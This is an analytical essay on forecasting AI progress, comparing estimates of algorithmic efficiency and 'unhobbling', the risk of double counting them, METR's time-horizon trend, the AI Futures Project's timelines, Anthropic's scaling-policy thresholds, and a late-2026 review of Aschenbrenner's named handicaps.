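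The error compounds, so after four years the estimate of the forecaster who counted post-training twice is too high by a factor of 3^4, or 81, which is 1.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Aschenbrenner's whole forecast for the four years after GPT-4 was 5 OOMs. If a forecaster uses the text-based measure and leaves out unhobbling, the estimate is too low by the same factor.

Aschenbrenner took his rate of half an order of magnitude a year from image recognition and text prediction, so his algorithmic efficiency figure left room for unhobbling as a separate third category. Someone who repeats his method today with a benchmark-based rate would count some unhobbling gains twice.

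### A best guess of ten times a year

Anson Ho, first author on both language-model studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that efficiency, including post-training, grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. None of the estimates he reviewed fully captured post-training. The only yearly figure he found for post-training alone was an informal, unexplained estimate of threefold a year in Anthropic's safety policy.

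Removing the text-based part from the total cannot show how large unhobbling is, or even that it is separate from efficiency. If the total is 10 times a year and the text-based part is 3 times, everything that text prediction misses is worth about 3.3 times a year, or half an order of magnitude. That would fit Aschenbrenner's guess that unhobbling was roughly as large as the other sources, but the remainder also includes training data aimed at benchmarks, and the text-based figure covers earlier years. At the bottom of Ho's range, the total is 2 times a year, which is smaller than the text-based part it is supposed to include.

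Comparisons between individual models are no more precise. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, which suggests that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, roughly matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would be a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

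Ho found his own best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year puzzling. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should have been about a million times as efficient, yet the two models are not that different in design. He thought the gain could plausibly come from a few old inventions that become more valuable as models grow, and from enormous improvements in training data.

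### Old inventions that grow in value

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from individual inventions. They removed modern components from small transformers and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together, the components and the transformer itself made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the gains from improving base models overlap, much as those from prompts and tools do.

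The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. They also calculated the effect of changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Before 2022, the standard advice put too much compute into model size. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this advice, which becomes less efficient as training runs grow.

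| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7× |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total, counted in OOMs. However, the total depends on extrapolating across about five OOMs of compute. As Ho points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the table is for 1.3 × 10^22. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises an earlier version of the work, which extended to 2025 compute levels. Ho reports that this version arrived at a total of more than 20,000 for a run of 10^23 FLOP. The current total is lower and leaves a factor of 6.5 of the original 22,000 unexplained.

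If the pattern holds at large scale, part of the progress that forecasters credit to better algorithms comes from more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

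This matters for Aschenbrenner's sum because GPT-2 was already a transformer. A rate that comes largely from switching from LSTMs to transformers is weak evidence about progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and weaker evidence about progress after that. To get another 2 OOMs of efficiency by the end of 2027, developers would need new inventions or better data. If they found neither, unhobbling would account for a larger share of any progress that did not come from compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not study reasoning training or scaffolds, so their results don't show how large that share would be.

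### How much is better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, proposed splitting progress into compute, algorithms and data. His main example was Qwen3, which is far better than Llama 2 despite an almost identical architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests used to compare models. Millidge compared this to an exam in which a child drilled for years by its parents beats one who grew up in the jungle, even if both have the same aptitude.

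He presented this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence, and suggested testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, so data contributed about twice as much in OOMs.

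Multiplying these gains gives 44, but the newest design with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest design with the oldest data, a gain of 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for the data and one for the design accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. The grid used a single training run for each combination, and the shortfall from 44 to 15 is a reason to be careful about multiplying even well-measured gains.

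Patel and Han's largest runs used roughly a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful filtering than large models, which can absorb lower-quality text. Patel and Han also think that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot show. Their experiment supports Millidge's view at small scale but doesn't establish whether it holds for the leading models.

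Text written to teach exam skills raises benchmark scores but does much less to help models predict Wikipedia articles. Better data is therefore a good explanation for fast benchmark-based rates, while scale-dependent inventions better explain the text-based estimate of 22,000. Ho adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks data explains better than scale.

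### Catching up at 60 times a year

The highest prominent estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing level of capability falls. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with record-low compute. A weighted average of the slopes was 1.76 OOMs a year, a nearly 60-fold reduction, while the median was 16-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

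Critics noted that the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, which suggests an unreliable method. One critic blamed a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, for setting the starting points too high. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the average fell only to 44 while the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections stand. Developers of later models have had more chance to train for the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, which a count of training compute misses. The disagreement was smaller than the headline suggests, because the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a factor of about 13.

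Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers can use distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it does not let the leading developer reach a new one, since there is no stronger model to copy. A forecaster who multiplies growth in the largest training runs by 60 is therefore applying a rate for followers to the leader. Adding unhobbling would also count reasoning training twice, because the models in Scher's data already include it.

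### Byrnes's five categories

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argued that a single efficiency rate mixes several unrelated kinds of progress. He disclaimed any expertise in training language models and asked for corrections. His scheme has five parts:

- Improvements to the learning algorithm, such as better network designs. Apart from the transformer and the correct settings for it, Byrnes put these at less than 10 times in total since 2018, or about 30% a year.
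- Methods that make long context practical, which he thought important but could not quantify.
- Engineering that gets more from particular chips, which has a ceiling because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better data, including expert-written examples and training on the output of stronger models.
- Changes that "are not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", including RLHF, reasoning training, tools and the ability to process images.

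Byrnes's last category covers much of what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling. A commenter replied that most of it is quantifiable, because a smaller model with RLHF and reasoning training can match a larger base model without them. The compute-equivalent gain relies on the same comparison. It is about 10 for reasoning training, but the measure does not work for tools such as a web browser. The category therefore includes both changes whose compute equivalent varies greatly between tasks and changes that have no compute equivalent.

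Byrnes answered that he wanted to know what the published growth rates included and did not mean to play down the rest. Besides the text-based estimate, he examined a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. He suspected that this figure counted some engineering twice. Suppose a company doubles its chips, communication between them reduces the usable share of their speed from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company's useful compute has doubled, but an analyst who counts the chips as a factor of 2 and the repair as an algorithmic gain of 1.5 would get a factor of 3.

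The claim that Amodei counted this way is a guess, and some commenters objected that he was describing the current rate rather than a seven-year average. But the example shows that double counting can occur between compute and efficiency as well as between efficiency and unhobbling.

Byrnes checked his scheme against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes divided the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. These factors are rough guesses chosen to fit the total. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the rates for recent leading models.

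### Where Aschenbrenner's boundary leaks

Long context is hard to classify under Aschenbrenner's distinction between better base models and better use of them. He listed it as unhobbling but described its effect as a gain in compute efficiency. Developers have to choose some of the memory-saving designs behind it before pre-training, but they can add other methods afterwards with a short period of training. Progress on long context was also less steady than progress on text prediction. According to Ho's earlier note on definitions, context lengths grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose dramatically after the introduction of FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer. Text-prediction loss fell fairly steadily throughout.

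Price evidence for algorithmic efficiency also includes some gains from unhobbling. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner supported his efficiency estimate with the cost of scoring about 50% on the MATH benchmark, which fell nearly 1,000-fold in less than two years. Google's Minerva had first reached that score with majority voting. Later models needed only one attempt, partly because their developers had trained them to write out good solutions. Under Aschenbrenner's own definition, that part of the saving counts as unhobbling.

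Aschenbrenner also noted that Gemini 1.5 Flash cost 57 to 85 times less than the original GPT-4 for performance somewhat below or near GPT-4's. Such prices reflect chips, profit margins and training on larger models' answers, as well as better base models. Byrnes thinks that training on larger models' answers is the main reason the cost of using models at a fixed quality keeps falling. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that savings in use may not correspond to savings in training. His efficiency rate came from other evidence, so the other influences on price weaken his support for the rate but don't mean that the rate counts any gains twice.

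Algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling are hardest to separate when the gain comes from training data. A developer can teach a model to solve problems step by step by fine-tuning a finished base model on worked solutions, or by mixing the same solutions into the last part of pre-training. Users may see little difference, but under Aschenbrenner's boundary, the gain would count as unhobbling in the first case and efficiency in the second. As developers put more such material into pre-training, the efficiency category will grow and unhobbling will appear to shrink, even if the total gain stays the same.

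### Separate or merged

The best argument for a separate category is that unhobbling differs from other algorithmic progress in cost, speed and who can do it. Reasoning training produced a large gain for a small addition to the training budget, while a better network design helps only when a developer trains a new base model. A new scaffold can improve a model within days, even one that has been in use for months. People outside the developer can build scaffolds, and those with the weights can also fine-tune the model. Two forecasts with the same total growth could therefore differ widely on who will have a capability and when. Gundlach and colleagues also favour several measures over one, pointing out that instruction training makes models more useful without making pre-training more efficient.

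One argument for merging the categories is that they depend on each other. Ho thinks that RLHF and reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the credit between the base model and this training. A second argument is that outsiders mainly see finished products, which combine the two. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that collects the group's work on the subject, now covers algorithms, data quality and training techniques together.

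Merging unhobbling with algorithmic efficiency is better for predicting when models will reach a given score, because it requires one measured rate, however uncertain, and leaves no gap or overlap between categories. Counting them separately is more useful for working out who can improve an existing model, how soon and at what price. Unhobbling then describes part of the total and should not be multiplied in as another factor. A forecaster who does want it as a factor has to pair it with a text-based efficiency rate and also needs a yearly rate for unhobbling, which nobody has measured well.

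## Forecasts that fold unhobbling into a single trend

Aschenbrenner treated unhobbling as a separate category but never estimated its total contribution. Other forecasters have either left it out or measured only what finished AI systems can do, so they don't have to estimate how much each source of progress contributed.

### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast based on "biological anchors". She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model with the algorithms of the time. Her anchors ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up (about 10^24 FLOP) to the computation in all of evolution (about 10^41 FLOP). She then projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when a developer could afford such a training run, and her median was about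 2050.

Cotra's forecast had no entry for post-training, tools or scaffolds. In principle, some of these gains counted as algorithmic progress, which she defined as the fall in the compute needed to train a transformative model, since better post-training can let a smaller model do the same job. But she based her rate of progress on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, a task where web browsing and chain-of-thought reasoning don't help. She also assumed that efficiency would double every two to three years, while they had found a doubling time of 16 months.

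Scott Alexander, who writes about AI forecasting, reviewed the forecast in 2026 and attributed most of its error to this number. He thought nearly everything else was about right. He also thought that even the full 16-month rate would have put the date much too late, which the table supports.

| Assumed growth in efficiency | Gain over five years | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years (the middle of Cotra's range) | 4× | 0.6 |
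| Doubling every 16 months (image recognition) | 13× | 1.1 |
| Doubling every 8 months (text prediction) | 180× | 2.3 |
| Tenfold every year (Ho's best guess, with post-training) | 100,000× | 5 |

Switching from image recognition to text prediction adds 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and switching to a rate that includes post-training adds another 2.7. Leaving out unhobbling may therefore have lowered the forecast more than relying on image recognition did. The comparison is loose because the tenfold rate also includes better training data, and because Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year compounds to anywhere from 32 to 300 million times over five years.

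Some of Alexander's readers suspected that a better rate would not have helped, because Cotra could have adjusted other inputs until the date looked reasonable. Alexander disagreed, because Cotra had little choice but to use Hernandez and Brown's study, the only one of its kind in 2020. Still, having more uncertain inputs makes it easier for a forecaster to arrive at a date that seems sensible.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

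Forecasters can avoid estimating most of these inputs by extending a trend in results. The most widely used trend is the growth of METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates by task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

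METR's time horizon grows with any improvement in an agent's base model, post-training, scaffold or use of thinking time, and METR doesn't need to know which improvement caused the growth.

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, as METR (2026) confirmed in January when it revised its tasks. The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of November 20. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked. For a doubling time of d months,

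growth in one year = 2^(12/d)

With d at 3.6, the result is 2^3.33, or about 10. The table applies several doubling times to a horizon of 27 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 89 hours | 2 |
| 5.5 months | 4.5× | 122 hours | 3 |
| 4 months | 8× | 216 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 270 hours | 7 |

Reasoning training, longer answers and better tools helped produce the tenfold growth in this trend. A forecaster who assumes that the trend reflects only better base models, and multiplies by another 3 for a year of unhobbling, counts their effect twice and raises the forecast from 270 hours to 810.

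A forecaster can reasonably add a gain that METR's setup leaves out. If a company's own scaffold made every model's horizon 50% longer, its agents would start at about 40 hours instead of 27. This one-time gain would raise the starting point without changing the growth rate.

### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because their times would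 understate how long those tasks take others. Only METR has the data to check this.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not always equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises more steadily outside that range, so this is a bigger problem for interpreting the early part of the trend than for extending it from 27 hours.

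The trend can also change speed. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The old rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. Because the tasks had changed by November, we can't tell whether her original forecast of 24 hours was right by comparing it with METR's estimate of 27 that month. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks at the time were long enough to test it.

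A long time horizon is also weak evidence about work outside the test, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best understood as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, since someone who knew the project might finish sooner. For its November report, METR added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, AI models designed new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful.

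Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans can't explain a gap that large. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. METR's trend is therefore good evidence about well-specified software tasks, but forecasting office work requires a separate estimate of how much carries over.

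### AI 2027 and its successors

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI developers automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Its *Timelines Forecast* uses two methods to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

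One method extends METR's trend to the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. The other estimates when AI should reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then adds time for the gaps between that benchmark and real engineering, such as working in a large codebase without constant feedback. Some of these gaps resemble Aschenbrenner's handicaps. But the method measures each gap by the time needed to close it, and developers might close it with a better base model, more reinforcement learning or a new scaffold.

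The horizon method includes the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The argument is that someone who can manage a two-month project needs few new skills for a four-month one. If the next doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for any number of doublings stays below

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon would then become infinite in just over four years. This assumption can matter far more than any adjustment for tools or prompts, and a few years of data can hardly confirm it.

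The AI Futures Project's next forecast, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. It measures progress in effective compute and has no separate term for post-training, because its software efficiency term covers anything in the training process that improves the leading models. It then links effective compute to METR's horizon, which also brings in the effects of tools and scaffolds.

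The AI Futures Model is a sensible compromise between a trend and a decomposition. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, had earlier tried to add up individual enhancements for SaferAI, and then recommended that future work track test scores directly. The model does much the same by using test results to set the scale, but it still separates growth in compute from growth in software.

Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, depending on the forecaster. Partly as a result, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

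By August they had become unhappy with the time horizon, since nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the scale, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

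months remaining = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The remaining time is 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, closer to the raw figures from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. Uplift combines even more factors than the time horizon does, since engineers can work faster just by learning to use the same tools better.

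All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because horizon, uplift and revenue are all measured on the same products over the same few years, and all three would probably slow down together if developers ran out of compute for reinforcement learning.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. The model was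 wrong about how soon AI would speed up its own development, and a separate category for unhobbling would not obviously have prevented that error.

Progress has been only somewhat slower than AI 2027 predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised the figure to about 75% with later data. The August update put it at 70% to 90%.

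### A policy that counted elicitation in months

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must test its models for dangerous abilities, did treat gains from unhobbling separately. The October 2024 version required a full reassessment if automated tests in risky fields showed a model to be at least four times ahead, in effective compute, of the last model fully assessed, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better measure of how much those methods improved a model.

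Overlap between the two conditions does little harm, because either one is enough to trigger a test and they aren't multiplied together. Counting the same improvement toward both would at worst lead to an unnecessary test. A forecaster who needs a total has to avoid this double counting because it would inflate the result.

Six months was a cautious choice if post-training gains grow threefold a year, the informal estimate Ho found in Anthropic's policy. At that rate, gains would grow by a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.7, in six months and take about 15 months to reach a factor of 4. But a fixed six-month interval is poorly suited to sudden gains. Reasoning training produced a gain equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute, and a similar jump could come in the first month. Anthropic would then have to rely on the automated tests to notice it.

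The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for overall progress, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation of that research must be a plausible cause. A trend is enough to judge the first condition, but judging the second requires separating AI's contribution from that of extra compute. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, not the progress it had observed from current models.

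### What a decomposition adds, and what it needs

Cotra's analysis of that threshold addresses a question that a single trend can't answer. If overall progress doubles in speed while compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, and she estimates 2.5 to 3. The exact factor depends on what the software rate includes, as these figures show for compute that grows fourfold a year.

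| | Software at 3× a year | Software at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 0.6 OOMs | 0.6 OOMs |
| Growth in software | 0.5 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| Total | 1.1 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs |
| Twice the total | 2.2 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs |
| Software growth then needed | 1.6 OOMs | 2.6 OOMs |
| Speed-up in software | about 3.3× | 2.6× |

The left column uses a text-based rate, and the right column uses a rate that includes post-training. Cotra then squares the speed-up to estimate how much faster researchers must be working, because her simple model gives equal weight to their labour and the compute for experiments. She gets about 11 times for the left column and 7 times for the right. The choice of how to count unhobbling therefore changes the estimate of how much AI is helping researchers.

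Such decisions also affect estimates of software's share of progress. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects figures ranging from 5% to 40% for a method based on text prediction, while Ho's informal estimate was about 50%, apparently because he included post-training.

Even a reliable total in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute has to be converted into abilities. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to do this for AI at about the level of the best human researchers. It suggests that a tenfold increase in effective compute could allow three times as many copies of a model, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able, measured against the spread of ability within a profession. One standard deviation takes someone from the middle of a profession to about the 84th percentile. The post estimates that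 effective compute has recently grown about 15 times a year, or 1.2 OOMs, which would add roughly 1.4 standard deviations of ability a year on top of the extra copies and speed.

The post presents this as speculative, and its evidence mixes different kinds of compute. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute. The reasoning model o3 also gained about one standard deviation over o1 in programming contests, with ten times the compute. But if that tenfold increase was in reinforcement learning, which then made up a small part of all training, total compute grew much less. An OOM in the o3 comparison would then take far less additional compute than an OOM in the GPT-4 comparison, and a forecast that assumes the same gain per OOM for both would misjudge the gain from the next one.

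A forecaster can also identify the right sources of progress but misjudge their rates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his March 2025 forecast, which named four drivers (pre-training, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolds) and predicted that all of them would keep working through 2028. They have so far, but his figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low.

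A decomposition's great advantage is that it can predict a change in the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and could no longer grow so quickly. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, two years of tenfold annual growth would give 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, while threefold annual growth would give about 240 hours, or six weeks.

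The slowdown had not come by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. The reasoning behind the prediction could be sound even if the date was wrong, because nobody outside the leading developers knows how much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, and AI's help with research may be making up for slower growth elsewhere. For forecasts of a year or less, METR's trend is the better guide because it needs only one rate, which researchers have measured fairly well. For forecasts of several years, a forecaster should still start from the trend but lower the growth rate to account for any sources of growth that can't continue.

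## The handicaps named in 2024, checked in late 2026

In June 2024, Situational Awareness listed five ways the best chatbots were still "incredibly hobbled". They had no long-term memory, could not use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, could hold only short exchanges, and knew nothing about the user's company or work. Aschenbrenner expected removing such limits to turn chatbots into remote workers by the end of 2027. With about a year left, developers have dealt with some of these limits much more thoroughly than others.

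### Thinking first and working alone

The first limit overcome was the lack of thinking. In mid-2024, a chatbot asked for an essay was like a person writing down whatever came to mind. OpenAI released o1 three months later, and the leading models now reason before answering. Reinforcement learning made this possible, at low cost at first and then at growing cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model the company released in September 2026 scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI also found that the model can solve problems with fewer written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the length of the written reasoning is becoming a poor guide to how much a model thinks.

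The limitation to short exchanges lasted longer. Aschenbrenner wanted a model that could go away for a day or a week, consult people and return with a finished report. On METR's well-specified tasks, the best public models now succeed about half the time on work that takes a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days. Few employers would accept that failure rate in unsupervised work. Models also cope better with interruptions. OpenAI reports that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and lost track of the original request. GPT-6 Astra can ask the user a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. Training and scaffolds both contributed to these gains.

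### Learning to operate a screen

A computer-use agent works in a loop. The scaffold takes a screenshot, the model outputs an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and the scaffold carries out the action and takes another screenshot.

The best-known test is OSWorld, which has 369 tasks in real desktop programs and checks the final state of the computer, for example whether a file has the right contents. According to Steel.dev, which tracks results for such agents, the original 2024 paper reported scores of 72.36% for people and 12.24% for the best model. The later scores in the table are for models without an elaborate scaffold. They come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a revised version of the test.

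| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best model in the original paper | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Models passed the human score in spring 2026, although the comparison is approximate because the people took the original version.

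Scaffolds helped a great deal at first. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks alone and 56.0% in Agent S2.5, a scaffold from the company Simular. The gain suggests that o3 had unused ability, though some scaffolds of the time also added ability from outside the main model. For example, another agent reached 51.0% by pairing o3 with Jedi, a small model trained to find the right place on the screen.

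The benefit has since shrunk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in a scaffold from the company Pointer, which also let it run code. In log-odds, which account for the 100% ceiling, o3 gained about 1.4 from its scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained about 0.5. The two scaffolds differ, but the smaller gain is consistent with developers having trained newer models to do what scaffolds used to do.

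In that training, developers show the model screenshots labelled with the positions of buttons and fields, so that it learns where to click. They can also train it to imitate recordings of people completing tasks. Reinforcement learning in copies of real programs then strengthens the actions that led to success.

Training on recorded demonstrations can greatly improve a model's ability to use a computer. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model that processes images and text, completed 3.9% of OSWorld tasks. OpenCUA-32B, which researchers made by training that model on such demonstrations, completed 34.8%.

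In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the interviewer and writer Dwarkesh Patel gave several reasons to expect slow progress. The internet supplied enormous amounts of text for pre-training but no comparable collection of screen recordings. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and processing images takes extra compute. Developers paid to get around these problems. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of companies building environments to teach models to navigate a browser or make financial models in Excel. He pointed out that people do not need to rehearse every program they might use.

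Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost matched people on the first test, but Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists it at only 35.8% on the harder OSWorld 2.0, even though the new test gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 77.9% with up to 500 steps. Step limits differ between parts of the ranking, so longer attempts may account for some of the gap. On the tasks that work offline, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

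### Memory in context, files and weights

An AI system can keep experience in its context, in files or in its weights. The context normally disappears when the session ends. Files last longer, but the model has to find the right note and read it again each time. A change to the weights alters the model itself, much as practice alters a person.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of learning across work assignments, describes lasting memory with an equation. In simplified notation, it is

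(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

where θ is the model's weights, s is everything the scaffold stores between sessions, e is the new experience and U is the rule for updating. In ordinary use of today's leading models, θ′ equals θ. Only the stored notes change.

Context windows have grown little since 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro already accepted more than a million tokens. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in early 2026 that several models accepted one to two million. But models have become much better at using long contexts. In one OpenAI test, a model must retrieve a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens of text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3%.

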